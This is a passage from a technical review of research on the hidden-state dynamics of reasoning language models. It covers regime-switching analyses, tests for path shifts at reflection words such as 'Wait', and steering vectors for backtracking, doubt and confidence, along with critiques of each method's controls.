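The number of regimes also affects persistence directly. Harrasse and colleagues prove that splitting one regime into identical copies can lower a model's persistence without changing its predictions. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of regimes for each model, and with five for every model, the Qwen results look quite different. The table gives averages over the four datasets, and its last row is from a test of the encoder. These tests did not include the 32-billion-parameter pair.

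| Persistence, base → reasoning | Llama-8B | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of regimes chosen for each model | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| Five regimes | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.82 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| Five regimes, encoder trained on random pairs | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.55 → 0.83 | 0.57 → 0.76 |

### Does the encoder create the persistence?

An encoder trained to place neighbouring sentences close together tends to put them in the same regime, whatever the model was doing. To test for this effect, Harrasse and colleagues retrained the encoder on pairs of non-neighbouring sentences drawn at random from the same trace, then fitted the switching model to the sentences in their true order. Persistence remained higher in the reasoning model for all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap widened in nine of them. The smallest gap was only 0.01, for Qwen-14B on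 MATH-500.

This largely answers the objection that training on neighbours creates the difference between the models. But the random pairs still come from the same trace, so an encoder trained on them learns to place states from the same trace close together. A regime could therefore represent a type of problem and persist because the problem doesn't change within a trace.

Principal components avoid this concern because they don't use training pairs. Harrasse and colleagues report that base and reasoning models still differed when analyzed with principal components, but persistence was markedly lower and the traces broke into more fragments. So the choice of encoder affects how long the regimes last, but not the direction of the difference between the models.

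They also shuffled the sentences of each trace before fitting the switching model. On GSM8K, the average stay in a regime fell from 7.98 to 3.04 sentences in the Qwen-14B reasoning model and from 3.20 to 1.96 in its base model. In all 12 combinations, the gap between reasoning and base models was larger when the sentences were in their original order. The regimes therefore depend on order, but this test can't settle the question about the encoder, which had already learned from the unshuffled traces. Settling it would require shuffling the sentences before training the encoder as well.

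Even in shuffled order, the average stay is 3.04 sentences, so neighbouring sentences share a regime about two-thirds of the time. If every trace used five regimes equally, neighbours would match only a fifth of the time. Each trace therefore seems to use only a few of the regimes, and some of the persistence reflects differences between traces rather than phases within them.

Two further controls tested other explanations. One used only GSM8K problems that both models of a pair had solved, about 1,100 for each of the two smaller Qwen pairs. The reasoning models still had longer average stays, at 4.73 sentences against 2.18 for Qwen-1.5B and 8.65 against 2.86 for Qwen-14B, so differences in accuracy don't fully explain the gap. The other control removed a term in the fitting procedure that the paper describes as encouraging persistence, and almost nothing changed. This is weaker evidence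 than it seems, because the published formula adds the same amount to every cell of the transition table, which pulls the table towards random switching rather than persistence.

None of these controls equalizes trace length, which limits how long a model can stay in one regime. A reasoning model that writes 60 sentences can stay in a regime for eight, which is longer than a base model's entire six-sentence answer.

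Two other results fit poorly with the idea that reasoning training creates persistent phases. Harrasse and colleagues trained a Llama-8B base model on 100,000 of R1's traces and measured it during training. The effective number of regimes rose in the first quarter of training, from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500, but persistence fell over the run. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that restoring it might take longer or fuller training. In all six comparisons on GSM8K and MATH-500, switching between regimes also improved predictions less for the reasoning models than for their base models. For Llama-8B on MATH-500, for example, the gain in $R^2$ over a single linear rule was 0.042 in the reasoning model and 0.116 in the base model.

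### Do the regimes match what the text is doing?

Harrasse and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, label each sentence of the GSM8K traces with a stage such as planning, computation, managing uncertainty or self-checking. They then counted how many sentences from each stage fell in each regime. In the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of the self-checks. In Qwen-14B, these two stages were concentrated in separate regimes. In each model, final answers were also concentrated in a regime that contained little else, whereas planning and problem set-up were spread more widely.

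This is the most direct evidence that some regimes correspond to kinds of work, but its strength depends on each regime's share of all sentences. If the Qwen-1.5B regime covered 20% of the sentences, 78% would be a strong match, but if it covered 70%, the match would be close to chance. A regime could also include most self-checks and still consist mainly of other sentences, so calling it "verification" would be misleading.

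The same regimes appeared to carry over between datasets. With an encoder trained only on GSM8K, the transition tables for GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro had similarity scores of at least 0.85 out of 1. But almost any two tables score high if their probabilities of staying in a regime are similar. For example, suppose two tables each have four regimes, all with a 0.8 probability of staying. If each regime in one table has only one possible next regime, while each regime in the other is equally likely to be followed by any of the remaining three, the tables' similarity is still about 0.88. The score therefore can't show that the phases come in the same order on different problems. Comparing the regimes' average positions gave scores of at least 0.76 for these three datasets, with weaker agreement for MATH-500.

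### Reflection, exploration and certainty

Jiang and colleagues also built transition tables, but they defined their states with word lists. The reflection list has 13 entries, such as "wait" and "recheck". The exploration list has 12, including "but" and "alternatively", and the certainty list has 14, including "therefore", "so", "first" and "then". At each token, they scored the listed words with the unembedding matrix and assigned the token to the state whose list contained the highest-scoring word.

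| Transition | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection to certainty | 0.13 | below 0.05 |
| Exploration to certainty | 0.16 | below 0.05 |
| Exploration to reflection | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Certainty to certainty | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Certainty to reflection | about 0.25 | 0.51 |

Jiang and colleagues call the pattern in incorrect traces a "hesitation loop", in which the model moves between exploring and reflecting without reaching certainty. They also report that the path bends most sharply when the model switches from exploring to reflecting.

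The probabilities differ greatly between correct and incorrect traces, but the labels are too crude to support the psychological names. Every number, name and punctuation mark gets one of the three states because there is no "none of these" category. "Then" and "next" count as certainty, although they often just introduce another step. The score is also based on which word the model is likely to write next, so the state is closer to a forecast of connecting words than to a measure of confidence.

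The states are also too short to be phases of checking or exploring, which should last at least a sentence. The procedure labels the trace token by token, and a staying probability of 0.37 means that the certainty state lasts 1.6 tokens on average. In incorrect traces, the average is 1.2. The table may still help predict errors, but it describes rapid changes in the probabilities of connecting words.

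### Less verification in failed traces

Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, used probes to score seven kinds of processing. Five of them, such as retrieving facts and doing calculations, concern the support for an answer. The other two are committing to an answer and verifying it. For example, if the question is whether someone born in 2000 could vote in the United States in 2017, the model commits when it chooses "No" and verifies when it checks that this fits the person's age and the voting rule.

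In Ding and colleagues' account of sound reasoning, support comes before commitment, and verification comes while the answer can still change. Their results across Qwen and Llama models indicate that failed traces had less verification relative to commitment. The shifts in timing varied with the model's architecture, so early commitment and late verification are not general signs of failure, although the account implies that a model could fail in either way. The seven scores can also be high at the same time, and Ding and colleagues do not treat them as separate stages.

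### When the regimes only follow position

The phases a method finds can partly reflect where steps fall in the trace, without the researcher noticing. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) divided the reasoning of three small chat models into steps, sorted the steps into five clusters with k-means, and counted the transitions between clusters. After reading the steps in each cluster, they gave the clusters names such as "problem framing" and "answer synthesis". They cited as support that the clusters tended to occur at different points in the trace.

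But their features would produce such an ordering by themselves. For each step, Yu and colleagues multiplied the matrix of token states by its own transpose, which gives a matrix $\tilde G_t$ that summarizes the size and spread of the states. They added this to the total from all earlier steps:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \tilde G_t$$

The features were the 64 largest eigenvalues of the total. Adding a matrix of this kind never reduces any of these eigenvalues, so the features only grow as the trace goes on. K-means would therefore tend to separate early, middle and late steps even if the model did the same kind of work throughout. The published phase names also don't follow a natural order. On questions about social situations, "answer synthesis" usually comes third of five, before "scenario description" in fourth.

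Computing the features from each step separately would remove the built-in growth. Position could still influence the hidden states, so a researcher should also check how well position alone predicts the clusters.

### Checks for a real phase

The choice of the number of phases is the first place where a researcher can impose structure. Harrasse and colleagues chose it with the Bayesian information criterion,

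$$\text{BIC} = -2\ell + n \log N$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $n$ the number of fitted parameters and $N$ the number of sentences. The lowest value wins. The trouble is that more data justify more regimes. Suppose an extra regime needs 20 parameters and improves the log-likelihood by 0.1 per sentence. With 100 sentences, the improvement lowers BIC by 20 and the penalty raises it by 92, so the criterion rejects the extra regime. With 1,000 sentences, the figures are 200 and 138, and it accepts the same regime. Reasoning models usually write more sentences than base models, so they could end up with more regimes for this reason alone. Researchers can fit every model to the same number of sentences and report results for several values of $K$.

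A stronger test is to fit the model on some questions and predict the next hidden state in traces of other questions. The estimate of the regime at sentence $t$ must use only sentences up to $t$, because the usual forward and backward passes also use later sentences, which would leak the answer into the prediction. A switching model should beat a single linear rule, as Carson and Reisizadeh's did. It should also beat a model whose rule depends only on position, such as one rule for each third of the trace. If it doesn't, the regimes predict no better than a division into beginning, middle and end.

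Scrambling the regime labels after fitting is a much weaker test. Harrasse and colleagues did this while keeping the rules of motion fixed, and predictions became much worse. But the fitting procedure had chosen the labels to suit those rules, so scrambling them would worsen predictions even if the regimes were arbitrary divisions of a smooth curve.

Shuffling the sentences is more useful, provided the researcher repeats every fitting step that depended on their order, including training the encoder. The shuffled traces then show how much persistence to expect by chance, given that some regimes are more common than others and that traces differ. The transition table can also be used to test whether the next regime depends only on the current one. If it does, the chance in the two-regime example that the second sentence after an exploring one is also exploring should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3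 = 0.84. An observed figure far from 0.84 means the next regime depends on something else as well. Harrasse and colleagues ran this test and found that the reasoning models came closer to the expected values than shuffled sequences did.

Agreement with the text justifies a name such as "verification". Two people, or a person and a judge model, should label the same sentences without seeing the regimes, and the researcher should report how often they agree with each other. The regimes should match the labels more often than each regime's share of the sentences predicts, even among sentences at similar positions. For example, a verification regime should distinguish the checks in the middle of a trace from the calculations around them.

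## Testing for abrupt shifts at "Wait" and other reflection words

A reflection marker such as "Wait" is the most visible sign in a trace that the model may be switching from one kind of work to another. If the hidden-state path changes abruptly at the marker, the marker could be used to locate a phase boundary in the text. But the path might change before the model writes the word, or the change might only reflect the processing of an unusual word. Aligning many traces at the marker can help distinguish these possibilities.

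### The aligned test

Number the tokens so that the marker is at 0, the token before it at −1 and the token after it at +1. The model chooses the marker using the state at −1, so any preparation must show up there or earlier. The test then has four steps:

1. At every position from, say, −50 to +50, compute the speed and the cosine between successive steps. This requires the state at every token.
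2. Average over the markers within each trace and then over the traces, so that a trace with 30 markers doesn't count 30 times.
3. Repeat this for sentences that open with ordinary words such as "So" or "Now", and for sentences that open with words as rare as the marker.
4. Compare the average state before the marker with the average state after it, leaving out the marker itself, and do the same for the other openings.

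To tell whether a jump at "Wait" has anything to do with reflection, a researcher needs to compare it with jumps at both ordinary and rare sentence openings. Ordinary openings show how far a path moves at any sentence boundary, and rare openings show how far it moves because a word is unusual.

For example, suppose the state is a single number that normally rises by 1 with each token.

| Position | −4 to −1 | 0 | +1 to +4 | Step into marker | Average after minus average before |
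|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Effect of the word only | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Lasting change | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 7 | 11 |

The step into the marker is 7 in both of the last two rows, but in the middle row the path turns straight back and continues as before. An unusual word can cause this by itself, because the state at a token partly reflects that token. The two fast steps and sharp turn could easily be mistaken for a change in the model's reasoning. Only the comparison of averages distinguishes them from the lasting change in the last row.

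A lasting change is stronger evidence, but it could still come from the wording, since the sentences after "Wait" contain more questions and more phrases like "let me check". To measure the word's own effect, one can stop the model just before a marker and continue the same text many times, with "Wait" in half the runs and "So" in the rest. The paths are identical up to position −1, so any average difference afterwards comes from the choice of word.

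Markers also tend to come close together. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) groups backtracking events into bursts when they start no more than 500 words apart. Within a burst, the 50-token "before" window for one marker may include the tokens just after an earlier one. Testing only isolated markers avoids this contamination, but isolated markers may not be typical.

Averaging across traces can also hide an abrupt shift. If the path shifts sharply 5 tokens before the marker in one trace and 30 tokens before it in another, the average shows a gradual slope. Researchers should therefore also check individual traces, or run the test in reverse by first finding sudden changes in the hidden states and then reading the text there. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) uses the reverse test and includes a manual analysis of 151 sudden changes.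 These were most often routine shifts, such as starting a calculation, so a sudden change in the hidden states isn't specific to reflection.

A model can change course without writing a reflection word such as "Wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their hidden states without writing out the steps. It counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three steps in a row and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases for one version of the model. An aligned test could use these reversals as its events, so that it wouldn't depend on any particular word.

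### How sharply TRACED's paths bend at transitions

Jiang and colleagues measured how curvature and displacement change when a trace moves between their reflection, exploration and certainty states. Curvature changed most on moves from exploration to reflection (about 0.042) and also changed on moves from certainty to reflection (about 0.031). Displacement changed most on moves from exploration to certainty (0.076) and was also high when the model stayed in certainty (0.050). They interpret curvature as a sign of uncertainty and displacement as progress.

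Moves to certainty, marked by common words such as "so", only loosely resemble the control with ordinary openings, because Jiang and colleagues did not match the transitions by position in the sentence or word rarity. They also report the change at the transition itself, which can't show whether the path stays on a new course.

The labels and the curvature also come from the same hidden state. A label changes only when the scores for the next word change, and TRACED measures movement by its effect on those same scores, so the method guarantees some movement at a transition. This doesn't explain why one transition bends the path more than another, but it makes 0.042 hard to interpret without a comparison that uses labels from the text.

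### The state just before "Wait"

Several studies looked for changes in the hidden state before the reflection word rather than a jump at the word itself. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the state at the token immediately before "wait", often a full stop or a word such as "But", with the state at identical tokens that had no reflection in the next 100 tokens. Using identical tokens removes the effect of the current word, which is the main weakness of measuring the jump at the reflection word.

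Zhu and colleagues studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and the Qwen2.5 model it came from. At layer 15 of 28, the two groups of states were clearly separate in both models. The Qwen model reflected in only 0.6% of its own responses to MATH-500 problems, but this rose to 18.6% when it was given the R1-trained model's reasoning up to the point of reflection. They conclude that models acquire the capacity for reflection before any reasoning training. Imitation could explain part of the rise, since the inserted text is in the style of a reasoning model.

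The separation is evidence that the hidden state differs before the model writes the word. A difference at layer 15 is more informative than one at the last layer, where the state has to give "wait" a high probability. However, the separation is shown only in a two-dimensional plot made with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and a probe tested on new questions would be more convincing.

The 100-token rule also makes it hard to say when the difference arises. It excludes full stops one or two sentences before a "wait", which are the most useful comparisons. The remaining full stops come from stretches without reflection, such as a routine calculation or a final summary. The plot could therefore show a difference between passages with and without reflection, rather than a change at the "wait" itself. Repeating the comparison one, two and five sentences before the marker would show how early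 the states diverge.

Zhu and colleagues then subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a "self-reflection" direction, which they used for steering. A 7-billion-parameter R1-trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 went from 92.7% to 93.5% when they strengthened the direction, while its responses grew from 3,585 to 8,959 tokens. When they weakened it, responses shrank to 2,439 tokens and accuracy was 91.2%. The direction influences how long the model writes, but length is only a rough guide to how much it reflects.

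They also found that the direction differed substantially from the embedding of "wait", the vector that represents the word as input, and took this as a sign that the direction captures more than the word. That test is incomplete because a state that predicts "wait" has to match the word's row in the unembedding matrix, which may differ from its input embedding.

### Features that raise or lower the chance of "wait"

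In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) split the hidden state before "wait" into features. They trained a crosscoder on the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces and those of its base model. A crosscoder is a network that describes the hidden states of two models as combinations of shared directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. For each of 32,768 features after layer 15, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if the feature were set to zero. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

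The features that raised it were mostly active in backtracking passages, on words such as "wait" and "But". Those that lowered it were more varied, and some were active where the model restarted or concluded. One responded to full stops at the end of the reasoning. So the state before the marker seems to contain information about alternatives to "wait" as well as the word itself.

To test this, Troitskii and colleagues steered the model with each of the 100 features on one problem, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. For many of the features that raised the chance of "wait", strengthening the feature quickly produced strings of repeated "wait"s, and reversing it made the word disappear. They suspect that these features simply produce the word. Strengthening features from the other group changed the reasoning more clearly. For example, the model returned to its original approach,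 expressed uncertainty or recalled irrelevant facts.

They also tried four features on 100 MATH-500 problems, where the model's normal accuracy was 81%. The three features that lower the chance of "wait" gave accuracies of 84%, 81% and 79%, and the one that raises it gave 61%. All four made the responses longer, by a median of 21% to 45%.

These experiments show that steering along directions found just before "wait" can affect what follows. But the steering continued for up to 200 tokens on the prime problem and for the first 100 tokens on MATH-500, so the results don't show that the state at that one token determines the later path. A more direct test would change only the state at −1, keep the next word the same, and check whether the later path still changes.

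### How the signal develops through the layers

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, traced the hidden state of the token before "Wait" through the layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate state to see which words that state would make most likely. Their samples from 200 school mathematics problems contained 535 reflection markers from a 7-billion-parameter R1-trained model and 1,553 from Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

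| Stage | R1-trained 7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (36 layers) | What Du and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8–15 | 11–22 | A direction for how much to think, linked to words like "detailed" and "concise" |
| Turning point | 16–21 | 23–27 | Words like "but" and "however" compete with "so" and "therefore" |
| Visible behaviour | 22–27 | 28–35 | "Wait" and similar words become likely |

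They identified the control stage separately, by comparing prompts that asked for detailed reasoning with prompts that asked for concise reasoning. Adding "Be detailed" to the prompt, or steering along the control direction, shifted the middle stage towards "but" and "however" and made reflection words more likely in the last stage. Adding "Be concise" or steering the other way had the opposite effect. The steering results also held for the R1-trained model with "Hmm" as the marker and on medical questions.

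The interventions support a causal link from the control direction to word choice. The description of the middle stage is less certain because the samples all come from positions just before a marker. "But" and "so" might compete in the same layers at the end of any sentence. The word lists are also imperfect. For example, they classify "Alternatively" as a non-reflection word, although other studies treat it as a reflection marker.

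More importantly, these stages occur across the layers at a single token. They show how a signal for "Wait" builds up within one forward pass, but the path across tokens could still change gradually, suddenly or hardly at all.

### Different uses of "Wait"

In the fence-post trace, "Wait" introduces a correction. If the model had written "Wait, let me double-check" after finding 13, the word would have introduced a check of a finished answer. An aligned test that mixes the two uses could miss a real effect. If only a fifth of the markers come with a lasting shift, the average shows that shift at a fifth of its size.

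Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, separated uses of "wait" by tracking how likely the model was to give the correct answer. They cut each trace off at successive points, asked the model for its answer, and recorded the probability of the correct one. This probability often rose suddenly, and they defined the jump as the point where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four. They called a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and one after it "recall".

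R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B on only about 1,000. In a comparison of the two, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "wait"s, but each was only about a quarter as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points in the answer's probability. The smaller training set was enough for the model to learn to write the word, but apparently not to use it as effectively.

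The labels depend only on where each "wait" falls relative to the jump, so a "wait" labelled as a rethink may introduce a pointless check. Even a steadily rising probability has a point of largest increase. Rises after a rethink "wait" are partly expected, since the jump comes later by definition. Hwang and colleagues call their analysis correlational. A researcher could test whether "wait" itself matters by comparing the rise after it with the rise after "So" at similar distances from the jump. For the aligned test, it would be safer to classify each marker from the sentence it opens, because sorting markers by what later happens to the answer over-selects those that come before a change.

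### What happens without the word

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, made reflection words such as "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but" and "check" almost impossible to generate by giving them a very low score at each step. On three mathematics competitions, this shortened the traces of three reasoning models by 13% to 31% and changed accuracy by between about −2 and +6 points. Accuracy fell more on some visual tasks, by up to about 7 points.

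The models still sometimes checked their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B identified a solution to an equation as invalid and discarded it without using a listed word. So a model can correct itself without these words, and a researcher who looks only for them will miss some corrections.

Hwang and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy for R1-32B. When they suppressed the words most associated with its incorrect traces, including "wait", "alternatively" and "but", its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Suppressing words associated with correct traces lowered it only to 80.2%. But the two studies used different models, word lists and benchmarks, and banning "but" or "if" affects far more than reflection.

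Neither experiment tracked the hidden states. Tracking them could help show when the change begins. If a model is about to write "Wait", the researcher forces a different word, and the path still shifts in the same way, then something before the marker must have caused the shift.

### Where the word comes from

DeepSeek-AI's report of a sudden rise in the use of "wait" during reinforcement learning encouraged the idea that models acquire the word along with reflection. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited, Not Invented*, using models with known training histories. In 18 runs, they applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one model started to write "wait" at a meaningful rate.

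Models usually learned "wait" from training data. Thirteen of 14 models began using it after training on reasoning traces, and OLMo-3 learned it in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. During that stage, the word's rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning from the finished base model then increased the rate from about 5 to 12.7. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to use "wait" and then trained it with their own reinforcement learning recipe. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

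A model can learn to reason better without using "Wait", and a path shift at "Wait" in one model needn't appear in another. Differences between models at this word may also reflect how each learned to use it.

Kou and colleagues also tested what prompts the word "wait". They gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with an inserted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences.

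| Model | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

"Wait" is clearly more likely after an error, but it also appears after many correct steps. If one partial solution in ten contained an error, only about a quarter of the trained model's "wait"s would follow an error. Most of the markers in an aligned test could then be routine checks that are unlikely to change the path.

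### An abrupt shift or an earlier change?

The evidence that the model prepares for "Wait" before producing it is better than the evidence for an abrupt shift at the word. The states that Zhu and colleagues compared already differ at the preceding token, and the error experiment shows that the cause can lie further back in the text. But the path may not have been changing since then, because the model could attend to the earlier error and form the signal for "Wait" within a single token. This would be consistent with the stages that Du and colleagues found.

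The main evidence for an abrupt shift is TRACED's curvature values, but TRACED did not compare them with values at matched words or measure what happens afterwards. None of these studies compared the path's speed and direction before and after "Wait" with those around other sentence openings, so it is unknown whether the path makes a lasting change of direction there.

Kou and colleagues' paired solutions would be a good starting point for testing this. The two paths are identical until the error, so a researcher could measure how far apart they are at each later token. A third copy with a harmless change, such as the same number written differently, would show how much separation any edit causes. If the error copy moves away steadily before "Wait", the path is changing in advance. If the extra separation appears only once the word is in the text and then persists, the shift happens at the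 marker.

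## Finding directions for backtracking, doubt and other behaviours

Zhu and colleagues lengthened or shortened traces by steering along a direction taken from the states before "wait". Other researchers have used the same method for behaviours such as expressing doubt or trying an example. A direction for backtracking could help us study paths, because each state's position along it might show where the model is about to change course. That only works if the direction tracks backtracking in ordinary traces, which a successful steering experiment doesn't prove.

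### From labelled sentences to a direction

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Generate traces and have people or a judge model label each sentence by behaviour.
2. At each layer, average the hidden states of the sentences that show the behaviour, and separately average those of the rest.
3. Subtract the average for the rest from the average for the behaviour.
4. Choose the layer where the resulting vector has the most effect on the output.
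5. Add or subtract the vector while the model works on new problems, and count how often the behaviour occurs.

The result of step 3 is the difference of means,

$$u_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} h_\ell(i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{j \in D_-} h_\ell(j)$$

where $D_+$ contains the states with the behaviour and $D_-$ the others.

Suppose each state has two numbers. Two backtracking states are (4,1) and (6,3), with an average of (5,2), and two other states are (1,2) and (3,4), with an average of (2,3). The direction is the difference between the averages, (3,−1). A state's dot product with the direction measures how far along it the state lies, and is 13 for the backtracking average and 3 for the other average. A new state at (2,2) scores 4, so it looks like ordinary reasoning. Adding half the direction moves it to (3.5,1.5), which scores 9 and is closer to the backtracking average.

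Some studies use the whole dataset as $D_-$. If every state counts equally and a fraction $f$ of them show the behaviour, this multiplies the vector by $1-f$ and leaves its direction unchanged.

The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two groups. Backtracking sentences contain "Wait" more often than other sentences and rarely come at the start of a trace, so the vector may partly represent wording or position.

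### Steering towards backtracking, doubt and examples

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied this procedure to three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, such as spatial reasoning and probability, and let the models write up to 1,000 tokens on each. GPT-4o then labelled each passage as one of six behaviours. Deduction and setting up the problem were about as common in ordinary models, so Venhoff and colleagues steered only the other four. The table gives the layer they chose for steering each behaviour and the behaviour's average share of sentences in a comparison of five R1-trained models with five ordinary ones.

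| Behaviour | Share, R1-trained | Share, ordinary | Layer, Llama-8B | Layer, Qwen-1.5B | Layer, Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 4% | 1% | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 9% | 2% | 12 | 18 | 29 |
| Testing an example | 6% | 5% | 12 | 15 | 29 |
| Adding knowledge | 15% | 24% | 12 | 18 | 24 |

For each labelled passage, they averaged the states of up to ten tokens, including the token just before the passage. They then rescaled every vector to the length of the average hidden state at that layer, so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the same vector length for each behaviour.

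To choose the layer, they estimated how much adding the vector would change the next-token probabilities. Rerunning the model for every layer and passage is slow, so they used a linear estimate called attribution patching:

$$\Delta L \approx u_\ell^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here $L$ measures the change in the output. The paper suggests using the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. But the KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and the estimate would be zero for every vector. Anyone reusing the method needs either a different measure, such as the log-probability of the next token, or a full rerun of the model. Venhoff and colleagues also avoided the earliest layers of the Llama model, where the vectors closely resembled the embeddings of particular words.

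They tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. In all three models, adding a vector made its behaviour more common and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. For instance, when they added the "knowledge" vector on a question about drawing hearts from a pack of cards, the model recalled the four suits and the formula for combinations before starting to calculate. They show the size of the effects only in a bar chart. Backtracking is also rare. At the average rates in the comparison, 50 traces would contain about 55 backtracking sentences, so a measured drop depends on few cases.

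Venhoff and colleagues found that most of the directions had low cosine similarity with one another, which they take as evidence of distinct mechanisms. The directions for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, but some of that overlap could come from the labels. GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages, and a sentence like "Wait, I'm not sure that's right" fits both categories. GPT-4o also counted the behaviours after steering, so any consistent error in its labels would affect both the vectors and the test.

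### A backtracking direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether a model already has a backtracking direction before reasoning training. They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences in traces written by the R1-trained Llama-8B model. Then they fed the same traces to its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a difference of means from the base model's states at layer 10.

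They took the states from five tokens starting 12 tokens before each backtracking sentence, usually near the beginning of the previous sentence. This kept "Wait" out of the average and gave a stronger vector than using the start of the backtracking sentence. The table shows the percentage of the reasoning model's words that were "wait" or "hmm" when they steered it with vectors from its own states.

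| Strength | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States from 12 tokens earlier | 0.7 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 52.4 | 19.4 |
| States from the start of backtracking | 0.7 | 1.6 | 10.8 | 10.3 | 1.5 |

The vector from the base model worked about as well as the one from the reasoning model, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of less than 0.02. But neither vector, at any strength, made the base model write "wait".

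Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that comes before backtracking, and that reasoning training teaches the model to use it. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a Qwen model.

The evidence for what the base model lacks is weaker. Counting "wait" would miss cases where the base model changed its approach without using that word. Kou and colleagues found that models usually pick up the word from training data, so what the base model lacks could partly be a habit of wording. Steering the base model while it continues a reasoning model's trace would be a fairer test, because the style of that text already makes "wait" plausible.

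Two results suggest that the vector does more than raise the probability of "wait". Ward and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and averaged the resulting scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". The base-derived vector from layer 10 gave these tokens no significant boost. Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. The base model also did not respond to the vector, although simply making "wait" more likely should have worked there too.

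This rules out a direct boost to "wait", but not an indirect one. More than 20 layers process the state after layer 10, and one of these layers could turn the vector into a signal for "wait" without the model reconsidering the problem. At a strength of 8, the model repeated that 1011 was not prime amid a string of "wait"s, which looks more like mechanical repetition than a search for a better approach.

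The direction is also poor at detecting backtracking in a hidden-state path. In unsteered traces, it was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. In a shorter account of the work, *Reasoning Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations*, they say they investigated whether it represents uncertainty but reached no clear answer.

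### Confidence and commitment to an answer

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested the link with uncertainty more directly. They studied the points where a model states a possible answer and either stops or carries on. They used three models with 32 billion parameters each and questions from five mathematics, science and general-knowledge datasets. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one answer, which it stated about five to nine times on average.

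They computed one direction for confidence and another for commitment. To find the confidence direction, they interrupted the trace after each proposed answer, had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ones. To find the commitment direction, they subtracted the average state at earlier proposals from the average at final ones, where the model was about to stop.

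Near the layers where the confidence direction worked best, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122. To compare their effects, Cheng and colleagues added or subtracted each vector at a single token, usually at a strength equal to the typical length of the hidden state there. The table gives the difference between subtracting and adding.

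| Effect | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1-trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a backtracking word, confidence direction | 58.5 points | 64.5 points | 74.4 points |
| Chance of a backtracking word, commitment direction | 55.6 points | 64.1 points | 81.4 points |
| Stated confidence (0–9), confidence direction | 4.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Stated confidence (0–9), commitment direction | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

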